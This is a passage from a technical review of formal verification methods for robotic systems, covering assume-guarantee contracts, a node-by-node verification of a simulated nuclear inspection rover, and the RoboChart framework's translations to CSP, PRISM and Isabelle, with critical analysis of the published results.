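Benveniste and colleagues developed a more general theory of contracts, which applies to hardware and physical parts as well as software. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin translated it into Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, because as far as they knew, nobody had formally proved any such framework correct.

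In their version, a state assigns a value to every variable in the system, and a component is the set of states that it allows. Connecting two components produces the set of states that both allow. A contract is a pair of sets, the assumption A and the guarantee G. A component implements the contract if each of its states either violates the assumption or satisfies the guarantee, that is, if the component is a subset of ¬A ∪ G.

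Different assumption-guarantee pairs (A, G) can express the same contract. Saturation removes this ambiguity by replacing G with ¬A ∪ G, and the same components still implement the contract. For example, if a radiation sensor's contract assumes a reading r ≥ 0, its saturated guarantee explicitly allows any status when r = −5.

Refinement describes when one contract can replace another. Contract C₁ refines C₂ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

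A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

If a new sensor node accepts all readings, treats negative ones as red and otherwise uses the old node's thresholds, its contract refines the old one. Engineers can then install the new node without rechecking the rest of the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues rely on the same idea when they replace one implementation of the Agent with another, but their calculus has no operation for comparing two contracts.

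For two saturated contracts, the composition is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G

When two contracts are combined, both components' guarantees must hold. The combined assumption is more subtle, because each component is part of the other's environment and may already provide what the other needs.

In a simplified rover, for example, the sensor assumes a reading r ≥ 0 and guarantees that the status is the right colour for r. The agent assumes that the status is one of three colours and guarantees that if the status is red, the command is to go to the exit. Any state with r ≥ 0 is in the combined assumption A. If the state satisfies both guarantees, the status is the right colour for r, so both assumptions hold. If it violates either guarantee, it belongs to ¬G. The environment therefore only has to supply a non-negative reading, because the sensor's guarantee covers the agent's assumption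 about the status.

This time, the combined guarantee also keeps the connection between radiation and movement. If r is 250 or more, the status is red, so the command is to go to the exit. R3 loses this connection because it drops the Radiation Sensor's guarantee from the conclusion.

Kastenbaum and colleagues proved in Coq that this composition has the properties the general theory requires. It is also the most precise contract that has them. Their formalisation has no streams and no "eventually", so it doesn't address the timing problem that makes R3 depend on persistence. Under their definitions, a component that allows no states implements every contract, because there is no state in which it could break one. Engineers therefore need to check separately that a component can exist.

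The theory also includes the quotient, an operation that finds the contract of a missing part. If the rover must leave at 250 or more, and the agent leaves when the status is red, the quotient would require the sensor to report red at 250 or more.

### Contract tools

Pacti, a tool for assume-guarantee contracts, can compute compositions and quotients and check refinement, but it currently supports only contracts made of linear inequalities, such as 0 ≤ r. Luckcuck and colleagues note that first-order logic, which they use, is more expressive and can state any Pacti contract, though they acknowledge that Pacti's operations are more developed than theirs. The greater expressiveness makes their rules harder to automate. According to Kastenbaum and colleagues, a computer can decide whether one contract refines another only if it can decide whether one set contains another. An algorithm can do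 this for linear inequalities but not for all of first-order logic.

AGREE checks models of a system's architecture by compositional reasoning, and OCRA checks whether temporal contracts refine one another. Luckcuck and colleagues note that neither tool explicitly supports different verification methods for different components. The difference from their own method may be smaller than it sounds, because their method has no formal link between an RCL contract and the proof or test that supports it. An engineer could likewise write a contract in AGREE and test the component in a simulator.

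CoCoSpec, the contract language used in the CoCoSim analysis of the grid rover, differs from RCL in two ways. It is designed for synchronous systems, whose components run in lockstep, whereas ROS nodes exchange messages as events occur. It also needs a contract for the whole system, written in advance, for Kind 2 to check, while RCL's rules derive a system-level property from the component contracts without needing one specified beforehand.

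To compare the approaches, Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules by hand to the contracts of the grid rover's navigation system. They applied R2 to the links from the goal-reasoning agent to the two planners it feeds, and R3 to the links from the planners and the battery monitor to the battery interface. They could derive that the rover's plans avoid obstacles and that the rover stays at the charger until fully charged, but not that the battery never runs empty, which Kind 2 had proved.

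Luckcuck and colleagues attribute this to the target that CoCoSim requires. They see the lack of a target as a benefit, because autonomous systems may have emergent properties that nobody thought to specify. But their rules are unlikely to find such properties, because each rule's conclusion consists of guarantees that someone has already written for individual nodes, under assumptions about other nodes. The rules can reveal that a guarantee depends on an unexpected assumption, which is useful, but they cannot produce new guarantees.

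### How many robots the method would suit

Luckcuck and colleagues estimated how widely their approach applies by reviewing 56 papers from their earlier survey, each of which verified an autonomous system. They judged that it would suit 20 of them. Of these, nine verified one component of a larger system, ten verified a whole modular system, and one used runtime verification.

Most of the others, 20 papers, were about swarms or other distributed systems. In these, an unspecified number of similar robots or programs produce the overall behaviour together, but the rules need a fixed set of nodes with known connections. Another four papers were about systems with no separate modules, typically controllers for avoiding obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues classified ten more as borderline. Nine of these involved a fixed team of robots or devices, which they thought they could handle by treating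 each member as a component, and the tenth described a failed verification attempt. The figures add up to 54, so two papers are unaccounted for.

The judgements came from reading the papers, not from trying the method on the systems. Only three of the 20 suitable papers verified ROS nodes, so RCL's links to topics and the monitors generated from them could be used unchanged in at most three cases.

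## A nuclear inspection rover checked node by node

The simulated waste store has 13 numbered waypoints. Waypoint 0 is the door, which is also the decontamination zone, so the Jackal has 12 waypoints to inspect. Luckcuck and colleagues adapted an existing simulation of the store and added the Agent, which decides where the rover goes next. They did not simulate the battery and assumed it would last.

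The mission has four requirements:

- REQ1: The rover inspects each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red").
- REQ2: Each waypoint needs at least one inspection.
- REQ3: If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the rover abandons the mission and returns to the entrance.
- REQ4: The mission eventually ends, either in success with every waypoint inspected or in failure because of high radiation.

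Luckcuck and colleagues checked each node with a different method. No formal link connects a node's contract to its check, so an engineer decides what evidence would show that the node satisfies its contract, and the value of each result depends on that decision.

### Localisation: a code review

Localisation must output one pair of coordinates, the rover's estimated position. Its contract has no assumption and lists its input as the empty set, because the contracts cover only the links between software nodes. The reviewers read the code and saw that the position message can hold only one position at a time.

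That is enough to satisfy the contract as written, but the contract is weak because a node that always returned the coordinates of the door would also satisfy it.

Luckcuck and colleagues intended a stronger requirement, that sensor noise should not shift the estimate while the rover stands still. They decided against testing this in Gazebo because its simulated sensors have no noise, so a steady estimate would have been weak evidence. For a regulator, they suggest driving a physical rover along several routes in a safe area and checking that the estimate settles within a set time. This would test steadiness, but the estimate could still settle on the wrong place.

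### Navigation: 47 drives in simulation

For Navigation, the team wrote a test agent that picked a random point in the store, drove there and stopped. If the point was inside a tank or a pillar, the agent picked another. The team then compared the goal with the rover's true position, which the Gazebo simulator provides exactly.

Over 47 drives, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal, with distances ranging from 8 to 43 cm. Luckcuck and colleagues give a standard deviation of 4 mm and conclude that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm away. They had set move_base's tolerance to 25 cm in x and y, and on this basis they confirm that Navigation meets its contract.

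The standard deviation can't be right. The best and worst drives lie 13.4 cm and 21.6 cm from the average, and the squares of these distances sum to about 646. Even if the other 45 drives were as close to the average as possible, the standard deviation would be at least √(646/47), or about 3.7 cm, which is nine times the published figure. The intended figure may have been 4 cm, which is just possible, but then the other 45 drives would typically have to lie within about 1.5 cm of the average.

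The worst drive, which ended 43 cm from the goal, is a bigger problem for the conclusion. If the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately, the rover can stop up to 25 × √2 = 35.4 cm away, at the corner of a square. If it applies to the straight-line distance, the limit is 25 cm. The average is within the tolerance, but the contract covers every drive, and this one exceeded both limits.

One bad drive is weak evidence for a failure rate. But if one drive in 47 missed the tolerance, about 23% of 12-drive rounds would include at least one miss. Luckcuck and colleagues have published their data in a public repository, so others may be able to count how many drives missed.

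Localisation error could explain the excess, though this is an inference. Navigation stops when the estimated position is close enough to the goal, whereas Gazebo reported the true position. An estimation error of 7.6 cm would be enough for a 43 cm miss on the square reading of the tolerance, and 18 cm on the straight-line reading. Such errors are possible even with noise-free sensors, because Localisation uses the Adaptive Monte Carlo Localisation package, which works with random samples of possible positions, and because wheel slip can make the odometry inaccurate. The rover may also have rolled on after the controller reported success. Recording the estimated position at each stop would distinguish these explanations.

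The experiment also tested something different from the contract, which compares the goal with the rover's estimated position, not its true one. Read literally, the contract is broken if Navigation reports arrival when the estimated position is even a centimetre from the goal. The contract needs a tolerance, and a separate contract would have to limit the error in the estimate.

### Radiation Sensor: a proof by hand

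Luckcuck and colleagues modelled the Radiation Sensor as a short program that copies the radiation at waypoint i into a variable called input. An if-then-else statement then sets the output to green if input is below 120, and otherwise chooses orange or red by comparing input with 250.

They proved four properties of this program in Hoare logic, which uses statements of the form {P} program {Q}. Such a statement means that if P is true before the program runs, Q is true when it finishes. For green, the statement is

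{radiation_at(i) < 120} program {output = green}

After the first step, input is below 120. The "then" branch sets the output to green, as required. The "else" branch would need an input that is both below 120 and at least 120, so the program never reaches it. The proofs for orange and red work the same way.

The full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250. This doesn't affect the reasoning, which depends only on the first threshold being lower than the second, but a machine-checked proof of the actual program would have exposed this kind of error.

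The fourth property, that the input always equals the radiation at waypoint i, is matched to the contract's requirement that the node marks waypoint i as inspected. The program has no variable for whether a waypoint has been inspected, so the proof shows that the program uses the right reading but not that it reports the inspection.

The contract guarantees nothing about negative readings. The program outputs green for them, so the rover would carry on with a broken sensor. The team's generated monitors check only guarantees, so they would not report the bad reading either.

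The proof also assumes that the sensor is at the waypoint. Suppose a waypoint is 1 m from a small, unshielded source, and the reading there would be 200, which is orange. Radiation from such a source falls with the square of the distance, so a rover that stopped 43 cm farther away would read 200/1.43², or about 98. That reading is green, even though every step of the Hoare proof would still be correct.

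### The Agent: from coordinates to beliefs

The Agent is a Gwendolen program made of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. It starts with the goal of inspecting waypoint 1. If it has no belief about danger and is not heading for the door, it records the belief going(1) and orders the move. When move_base reports success (code 3), the Agent deletes that belief, inspects, records inspected(1) and adopts the goal of inspecting waypoint 2. If it believes there is red or orange danger, it records going(0) and drives to the door. Once there, it prints "Decontamination" and does nothing more.

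The Agent's contract has three guarantees, which the rest of this section refers to by name:

- Move on: if the rover is at waypoint i, has inspected it, and the status is neither red nor orange, the command is to move to waypoint i + 1, or to waypoint 0 if there is no waypoint i + 1.
- Inspect: if the rover is at waypoint i and has not inspected it, the command is to inspect i.
- Exit: if the status is red or orange, or there is no waypoint i + 1, the command is to move to waypoint 0.

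AJPF cannot check these directly, because its formulas have no "for all" and it handles decimal coordinates poorly. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore translated each part of the contract into statements about the Agent's beliefs and actions. In the table, B means the Agent believes something, D means its last action was the one named, and the underscore stands for any value, here the move's ID number.

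| In the contract | In AJPF |
|---|---|
| The rover is at waypoint i | B going(i) ∧ B movebase_result(_, 3) |
| Waypoint i has been inspected | B inspected(i) |
| The status is neither red nor orange | ¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange |
| There is no waypoint i + 1 | B going(12) ∧ B movebase_result(_, 3) |
| The command is to move to waypoint i | B going(i) |
| The command is to inspect waypoint i | D inspect |

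The formal properties represent being at a waypoint as a belief about where the rover was heading, plus a report that the move succeeded. They also represent a command to move as a belief, so a program that recorded going(5) but never ordered the move would satisfy a property about moving to waypoint 5. In the published program, recording the belief and ordering the move are adjacent steps, so a reader can see that this doesn't happen.

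The "move on" guarantee turns into one property for each waypoint:

□(B going(i) ∧ B movebase_result(_, 3) ∧ ¬B danger_red ∧ ¬B danger_orange ∧ ¬B going(0) → ◇ B going(i + 1))

There is one property for each i from 0 to 11, and a separate one for waypoint 12, after which the rover should head for waypoint 0. The paper describes these as 12 properties plus "a 12th", but there are 13. The property for i = 0 holds vacuously, whatever the program does, because its condition requires the Agent both to believe going(0) and not to believe it. That leaves 12 properties that can fail.

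The translation drops the condition that the rover has already inspected the waypoint. This makes the properties stronger because they apply in more situations.

### A missed waypoint that the check allowed

The "inspect" guarantee, translated the same way, gives one property for each of waypoints 1 to 12, with the same condition on the left and ◇ D inspect on the right. The inspect action doesn't include a waypoint number, so if the Agent arrived at waypoint 4 and left without inspecting it, the property for waypoint 4 would still come true as soon as the Agent inspected waypoint 5. In a run without dangerous radiation, a program that inspected only waypoint 12 would satisfy all 12 properties.

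Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second set of properties, which require the Agent to eventually believe that it has inspected the waypoint in question. Inspecting waypoint 5 does not produce the belief inspected(4), so a skipped waypoint now counts as a violation. The published formula ends in ◇ B inspect, with no waypoint number, and would have the original flaw. This is probably a misprint for ◇ B inspected(i), which appears in the paper's translation table and fits its explanation.

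The repair relies on the program as well as the formula. The Agent's arrival plan records inspected(i) immediately after the inspect action, a step missing from the plan printed in an earlier version of the paper. AJPF can now check which waypoint the Agent believes it has inspected, but that belief is reliable only if the plan records it correctly.

The published plans suggest one way the rover could go wrong. Suppose it is driving to waypoint 5 when the Agent learns of red radiation. The danger plan adds going(0) but doesn't delete going(5), so when the rover reaches the door, the plan for a successful arrival still matches the old belief. If the interpreter tries plans in the order listed, the Agent would inspect at the door and record waypoint 5 as inspected. The paper prints only the main parts of the program, so another plan may delete going(5) first. But the repaired properties wouldn't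 reveal the problem, because they apply only when the Agent has no belief about danger.

### Guarantees that no Agent can keep

The contract has not been checked for consistency. It needs to be, because substituting particular values has already revealed a fault. If i is beyond the last waypoint, the "exit" guarantee requires a move to the door at all times.

A second fault remains even if i is limited to the current waypoint. If the rover is at an uninspected waypoint and the status is red, the "inspect" guarantee requires the command inspect(i) and the "exit" guarantee requires a move to waypoint 0. The Agent outputs one command, so it cannot satisfy both.

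This clash can occur even though the Radiation Sensor's contract sets the status only in response to an inspection, because the same contract allows any status while the rover is driving. It is hard to avoid at the door, waypoint 0. If the rover finds red radiation at waypoint 7, it drives to the door, which it has never inspected, and the status is still red when it arrives. Luckcuck and colleagues describe runs in which the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door.

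A related problem arises when the mission succeeds. When the rover returns to waypoint 0 with a green status, the "inspect" guarantee requires it to inspect there. The "move on" guarantee then sends it to waypoint 1, and the round starts again. This follows if the arrival report persists, which is also an assumption of the composition rules. The Gwendolen program instead stops at the door, which is sensible but violates the contract.

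AJPF could not have detected this difference, because the "move on" property for waypoint 0 is the vacuous one and the "inspect" properties start at waypoint 1.

The conflict over red radiation is also absent from the AJPF properties. The contract's "inspect" guarantee has no condition on radiation, but its translation applies only if the Agent believes there is no danger. This added condition makes the check weaker than the contract, but also makes it possible to pass. The word "eventually" also helps avoid the conflict, since it would allow the Agent to inspect first and leave afterwards.

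Both faults have simple fixes. The "inspect" guarantee needs the condition that the status is neither red nor orange, and the "exit" guarantee should refer only to the waypoint where the rover is, with an exception for the door.

### Replacing the Agent with a Dafny version

Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second Agent in Dafny to show that engineers can replace a node with another that keeps the same contract. This Agent's inputs are the list of 13 waypoints, the current position, the radiation status and whether the wheels are ready. It returns a list of commands, each pairing an action (inspect or move) with a waypoint number.

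Dafny proved that the list has these properties:

- If the wheels are not ready, the list is empty.
- If the wheels are ready and the rover is at a waypoint that it has inspected, with a green status, the list contains a move to some waypoint.
- If the wheels are ready and the rover is at waypoint i, which it has not inspected, the list contains "inspect i".
- If the wheels are ready and the status is red or orange, the list contains a move to waypoint 0.

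The contract's third type of status check, that the status is one of three colours, became a data type with three values. The main loop also needed a counter called time, which goes up by 20 on each pass until it reaches 200. Dafny needs this counter, which does not measure anything, to prove that the loop ends.

The clash disappears because the output is a list. When there is red radiation at an uninspected waypoint, the list can contain both the inspection and the move to the door, and the program adds them in that order. But requiring the list to contain certain commands is a weak condition. When the wheels are ready, a list of all 26 possible commands (13 inspections and 13 moves) would satisfy every condition above, and so would a list that sent the rover to the door before inspecting anything.

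The Dafny version is also weaker because its condition accepts a move to any waypoint, including the one the rover has just left, whereas the contract sends the rover from waypoint i to waypoint i + 1. The program calls a function that returns the next waypoint, so it probably behaves correctly, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

| Situation | Contract | AJPF properties | Dafny conditions (wheels ready) |
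|---|---|---|---|
| Green, waypoint inspected | Move to i + 1, or to 0 after the last | Eventually believes it is going to i + 1, or to 0 after the last | List contains a move to some waypoint |
| Green, waypoint not inspected | Inspect i | Eventually believes it has inspected i | List contains "inspect i" |
| Red, waypoint not inspected | Inspect i and move to 0 | Eventually believes it is going to 0 | List contains both commands |
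| An i beyond the last waypoint | Always move to 0 | No such i | No such i |

Strictly speaking, the two Agents satisfy different readings of the contract, both more reasonable than the original. Luckcuck and colleagues leave users to translate contracts correctly and consider systematic translation outside the paper's scope. They note that the data types differ and that converting between a list of pairs and the contract's commands is easy. The conversion is less simple than that, because someone has to decide in what order the rover carries out the list and whether it finishes the list before checking the radiation again. The Dafny program reads the status only once per call.

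The Gwendolen program that AJPF checks runs on the robot unchanged, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite the Dafny version in C++ or Python. But the Dafny version could be adapted to routes of any length, which AJPF cannot cover because it needs a fixed number of waypoints.

*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* argued that using several methods on the same component gives more confidence than using one. The Agent is the only one of the four nodes with two formal checks, but they apply to different programs, so neither result supports the other.

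### What happens at orange

REQ1 requires the rover to inspect each waypoint unless the radiation there is red, but the contract, the Gwendolen program and the Dafny version all send the rover to the door at orange as well as red. If the reading at waypoint 3 is 130, which is orange, the rover leaves waypoints 4 to 12 uninspected, even if none of them is red. Luckcuck and colleagues state that the Agent's guarantee directly supports REQ1, REQ2 and REQ3, but on a plain reading of REQ1, the guarantee conflicts with it. AJPF proved that the Agent always heads for the door when it believes the danger is orange, so the program will break REQ1.

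REQ3 is ambiguous because "too high" could include orange. But REQ1 equates "high" with red, and REQ4 allows a mission to fail only because of high radiation. Turning back at orange may be better for the rover's electronics, but it is worse for an operator who wants to know whether a barrel near waypoint 9 is leaking. Either way, someone has to change the requirement or the program.

REQ4 has another gap. The authors argue that it follows from REQ1 and REQ3, but the contract contains nothing about the mission ending. If move_base reports that a move has failed (code 2), the published plan prints "Failure" and does nothing else. The rover then stays where it is, even though it has waypoints left to inspect and the radiation isn't dangerous.

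## RoboChart: one robot model with several formal meanings

The rover teams wrote a separate model for each tool by hand, and they had no proof that the models described the same robot. With RoboChart, an engineer draws a single diagram of the robot's control software, and a program called RoboTool translates it into the input languages of several verification tools. A group at the University of York develops both as part of its RoboStar framework. *RoboChart* (Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the full definition of the language.

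RoboChart's diagrams are state machines, which roboticists already draw, though often without fixed rules for what the symbols mean. Miyazawa and colleagues used RoboChart to redraw a published diagram of a foraging robot that carries objects towards a nest and hands them to another robot after a certain distance. The original did not mark an initial state or make clear when the robot stops waiting for a handover. The redrawn version also exposed an ambiguity in what the robot does when it has just stored an object in the nest and has travelled beyond the handover distance. It can either go back for another object or stop and wait to hand over the one it no longer has.

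### The parts of a RoboChart model

A model of a complete application is a module, which consists of one robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform lists what the software needs from the physical robot: variables such as the distance travelled, operations such as move, and events such as the detection of an obstacle. It does not describe how the hardware provides them.

Each controller contains one or more state machines that run in parallel. Machines in the same controller communicate synchronously, so the sender and receiver take part in an event at the same moment. Communication with the platform is always asynchronous because a physical robot does not wait for its software.

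A state machine can wait in a state, but it must leave a junction immediately. A transition can have a trigger event, a guard (a condition that must be true) and an action. An engineer can add clocks for timing. The statement #T resets clock T, and since(T) is the time since the last reset. Guards can compare this time with a constant, but not with another clock. An engineer can also put a deadline on an action or make the machine wait for a set time.

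*Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM* (Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2021) added probabilistic junctions to RoboChart to model random choices. Its example is a robot that delivers mail between eight offices and chooses its moves at random. From office 1, the robot stays, goes to office 2 or goes to office 4, each with probability 1/3. The probabilities at such a junction must add up to 1, and its outgoing transitions cannot have guards.

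### A machine that avoids obstacles

One of RoboStar's standard examples is a small vehicle that searches for dangerous gas. One state machine analyses the air and sends three events to another machine, called Movement: turn (drive towards a possible gas source), resume (nothing found) and stop (dangerous gas). Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe a version of Movement with these states:

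- Waiting: the robot moves around at random. A turn event leads to Going.
- Going: if the robot meets an obstacle, Movement resets clock T and enters Avoiding.
- Avoiding: the robot stores its odometer reading as d0, changes direction and allows some time to get away. A turn event leads to TryingAgain.
- TryingAgain: the robot drives on. Another obstacle leads to AvoidingAgain.
- AvoidingAgain: the robot stores a new odometer reading as d1. If since(T) ≥ stuckPeriod and d1 − d0 ≤ stuckDist, it is stuck and Movement enters GettingOut. Otherwise, Movement returns to Avoiding.
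- GettingOut: the robot tries a short random walk.
- Found: the robot stops and drops a flag.

In almost any state, resume leads back to Waiting and stop leads to Found.

### CSP: which events can follow which

RoboTool translates each state into a CSP process and adds a process that stores the variables and evaluates the guards. FDR can then check the model for deadlock, where no further event is possible. FDR compressed the model of the whole gas detector, including Movement, to only 47 states and 702 transitions, and checked it for deadlock in 0.05 seconds.

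FDR can also check refinement, which means that the model never does anything that a specification, written as another CSP process, doesn't allow. For example, one requirement is that the robot drops a flag if it detects dangerous gas. Yan and colleagues phrase this as "when stop occurs, flag shall also be seen" and translate it into a specification that, with shortened event names, is

`Spec = CHAOS({all events}) [| {stop} |> (RUN({stop}) /\ flag -> Spec)`

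CHAOS allows any event. After a stop, the specification allows only more stop events until a flag event occurs, and then it starts again.

This formula does not match the English sentence. FDR checks it in CSP's traces model, which compares only sequences of events that have occurred. A robot that froze after the stop event would pass without dropping a flag, because it would never produce a forbidden sequence. CSP's stable-failures model can catch this fault because it records the events that a process can refuse.

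The formula is also too strict, because it forbids every other visible event between stop and flag. In the 2019 version of Movement, the robot brakes before dropping the flag, and braking calls a platform operation, which counts as a visible event. That robot would fail the check even though it meets the requirement. Yan and colleagues list "immediately followed by" as a pattern that their CSP templates can't express, but this template does express it, except that it allows repeated stop events.

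Plain CSP leaves out timing, so the untimed translation ignores clocks and deadlines. Plain CSP also cannot express how likely the robot is to get stuck.

### tock-CSP: deadlines

The timed translation uses tock-CSP, a version of CSP in which an event called tock marks the passing of one time unit. The translation represents a guard such as since(T) ≥ stuckPeriod as a Boolean variable. A separate process sets the variable to false when T is reset, then counts tocks and sets the variable to true once enough have passed.

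This makes it possible to check deadlines. The gas detector must record an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it. Yan and colleagues formalise this as an odometer event within one time unit of an obstacle event. The specification allows at most one tock before the odometer event, so FDR rejects any model in which more time can pass without a reading. But an odometer measures distance travelled, so the check does not show that the robot has recorded the obstacle's location.

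The odometer reading may also be on time only because the model assumes it is. In the 2019 version, the diagram gives the odometer a deadline of zero, which is a requirement on the hardware. In the model, no time can pass until the reading arrives, so the reading is always on time once Movement has responded to an obstacle. On a real robot with a slow odometer, it would be late.

If a model contains a deadline that it cannot meet, time in the model stops. This is called a timelock. Miyazawa and colleagues found deadlines that might not be met in a model of a swarm robot, where one controller depended on events that another sent asynchronously. A timelocked model can satisfy a deadline specification because no further tock occurs, so engineers need to check for timelocks separately.

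The length of a time unit is unspecified, so a tock could stand for a millisecond or a second. tock-CSP also has no probabilistic choice, so it cannot express a requirement to meet a deadline 95% of the time.

### PRISM: how likely an outcome is

For probabilities, RoboTool translates the diagram into the language of PRISM, which is based on a notation called reactive modules. A model in this language is a set of modules with variables and commands. A simplified command for the mail robot is

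`[move] p=1 & c>0 -> 1/3:(p'=1) + 1/3:(p'=2) + 1/3:(p'=4);`

If a move event occurs while the robot is at office 1 and its battery charge c is above zero, its next position is office 1, 2 or 4, each with probability 1/3.

Movement has no probabilistic junctions, but an engineer could add one to GettingOut. If each attempt to escape succeeded with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the robot would be free within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. PRISM could check a requirement that this probability be at least 0.95. The result depends on the attempts being independent, and a robot wedged under a shelf might fail every time.

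PRISM's variables have only basic types such as Booleans and numbers. The gas sensor in RoboChart's example sends a sequence of readings that can be of any length, and PRISM cannot express a property of all such sequences.

### Checking the mail robot

The mail robot is a published case with full checking times. Its battery starts with 20 units and recharges by 4 units at a time at the charging station, office 0. Yan and colleagues gave it three requirements:

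- For each of the eight other offices, the probability that the robot runs out of power there is below 0.5.
- The average number of moves before it runs out of power is greater than 8.
- There is a path on which it never gets stuck.

The PRISM model has 643,972 states. Nine positions, 21 battery levels, nine possible goals and three delivery stages give only 5,103 combinations. The model has about 126 times as many states, presumably because it also records how far each of the robot's three state machines has progressed. On a computer with a 1.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, PRISM took 40 to 44 seconds to confirm the 0.5 limit for each office, or about five and a half minutes for all eight.

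The requirements do little to ensure that the mail arrives. The 0.5 limit applies to each office separately, so the robot could meet it with a 12% chance of running out of power at each office and a 96% chance of running out somewhere. According to Ye and colleagues, every random choice away from the charger uses a unit of charge, even if the robot stays where it is. Twenty choices in a row that miss the charger would therefore empty the battery and strand the robot, which is certain to happen eventually if requests keep coming.

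The other two requirements are even weaker. The battery starts with 20 units and each move uses at most one, so the robot always makes at least 20 moves before it runs out, and the average number of moves cannot be 8 or lower. The last requirement holds if even one possible path satisfies it. A more useful requirement would limit the probability of running out of power during one delivery.

The table compares the size of this model with others from the same two studies. FDR had compressed the first three.

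| Model | Tool | States | Transitions | Longest time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled gas detector | FDR | 70 | 237 | 0.17 seconds |
| Swarm robot | FDR | 15 | 46 | 0.12 seconds |
| Autonomous gas detector | FDR | 47 | 702 | 0.06 seconds |
| Painting robot's voltage controller | FDR | 210,022 | 4,674,325 | – |
| Mail robot | PRISM | 643,972 | 1,405,869 | 43.8 seconds |

The FDR models are small partly because each variable can take only a few values. FDR needs finite types, so RoboTool replaces integers and real numbers with sets of two or three values unless the engineer chooses other values. If the only distances were 0 and 1 and stuckDist were 1, then d1 − d0 would always be at most stuckDist, and FDR would never explore a case where the robot had moved far enough away to count as free.

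### Isabelle: proofs over unbounded data

Isabelle, like Coq, checks every step of a proof, and it can find some steps itself. It can handle real numbers and sequences of any length because it reasons about them symbolically instead of listing their values.

One translation turns a RoboChart state machine into a Z-Machine, which is structured much like an Event-B model but has operations instead of events. Proving in Isabelle that the Z-Machine has no deadlock requires showing that some operation is always possible. In AvoidingAgain, for instance, one of the two transitions is possible whatever the values of d0 and d1, because the robot either counts as stuck or doesn't.

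Yan and colleagues used this method for the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle. The model has real-valued parameters, so FDR could not check it directly, but Isabelle proved automatically that it is free of deadlock. This is the only property they check with Isabelle, and it is a weak one, since a robot that switched endlessly between Avoiding and TryingAgain would also satisfy it. A Z-Machine has no built-in clock, so it cannot express the odometer deadline without an added variable for time.

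Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023), in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees*, use a different structure, the interaction tree, which represents a program as a possibly infinite tree of events and responses. Isabelle can generate a Haskell program from the tree, and a person can then act as the environment, choosing events and watching how the model responds. This revealed several problems in one RoboChart model.

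The generated program has to be deterministic, so when two transitions are possible, it uses a fixed order to choose between them. The foraging robot from the start of this section would always make the same choice after storing an object. An engineer could therefore miss a fault that occurs only with the other choice, whereas FDR explores both.

### Companion notations

A RoboChart model includes no physics. In Movement, operations such as move and changeDirection take no time, and the waiting times represent the actual motion. RoboSim, a related language for simulation, adds physics through its p-model, which describes the robot's body and how it moves. Its d-model describes the control software in a form closer to a simulation. A platform mapping connects the two models, for example by specifying what a call to move does to the continuous variables of the p-model. Engineers can then verify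 the combination as a hybrid system.

RoboWorld uses a restricted form of English to record assumptions about the robot's surroundings. RoboArch describes the layers of a robot's software, and RoboTool can translate a RoboArch model into a RoboChart outline. Yan and colleagues produced an outline this way for a robot that unscrews laptop screens, then filled in the details.

RoboTool accepts properties written in controlled English, such as "Movement is deadlock-free", and translates them for FDR or PRISM. RoboCert is the framework's property language, and *RoboCertProb* (2024) extends it to probabilistic properties. Engineers must write more complex CSP specifications directly in CSP unless a template covers them.

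### Whether the translations agree

If one diagram has several formal meanings, a result from one tool applies to the others only if the meanings agree. The York group has formal rules for most of the translations, but proofs that the meanings agree are harder to find.

The CSP translation is defined by a set of mathematical rules, which RoboTool's code follows closely. Miyazawa and colleagues treat this correspondence, along with their case studies, as validation, which is weaker than a proof that the code is correct. The timed translation reuses most of the untimed rules and adds clocks and deadlines. A model without deadlocks in the untimed version may still contain a timelock in the timed one. RoboTool checks both versions by default, and the user decides which result matters.

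The PRISM translation also has formal rules, but they cover only part of RoboChart. Ye and colleagues list the rules and their implementation among the paper's contributions, but not a proof that the PRISM and CSP models agree. They describe an earlier approach by Conserva Filho and colleagues that stays closer to CSP, adding a probabilistic choice operator and leaving the meaning of everything else unchanged. However, that approach can only check whether the model can reach certain states, requires users to write properties in CSP, and is supported by only one version of FDR.

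"Verified" in the title of the interaction-tree paper refers to code generation from Isabelle to Haskell, which preserves the meaning of the definitions. The researchers translated each RoboChart model into interaction trees by hand, then used FDR to check that five animated scenarios, two for the gas detector and three for a patrol robot, were possible under the CSP translation. They claim this "ensures" that their way of resolving choices is correct, but the checks show only that it worked in those five scenarios.

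Even correct translations would leave some differences, because the formalisms don't represent the same things:

- Time: PRISM counts transitions, whereas tock-CSP counts time units. A limit of ten means ten steps in PRISM and ten tocks in tock-CSP, and a machine can take several transitions between two tocks or none at all.
- Data: by default, RoboTool gives FDR a constant function in place of any function that the model leaves undefined. If the function that decides whether gas is dangerous always returned "false", the robot would never stop for gas, and the requirement to drop a flag would hold automatically.
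- Environment: FDR considers every order of events that the platform could produce. An animation covers only the events that a person chooses, and PRISM's results also depend on the probabilities in the model.

York's long-term plan is to base all the translations on one mathematical theory, Hoare and He's Unifying Theories of Programming, which would make it possible to prove that the translations agree. Until then, engineers can compare results where the tools overlap. FDR and Isabelle can both check Movement for deadlock, and *RoboCertProb* uses PRISM for reachability checks similar to FDR's trace refinement. A disagreement between tools could come from a fault in a translation or a difference in time steps or data types. The diagram may be wrong even when the tools agree, because every translation starts from it.

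## Proofs of safe motion and the monitors that tie them to a controller

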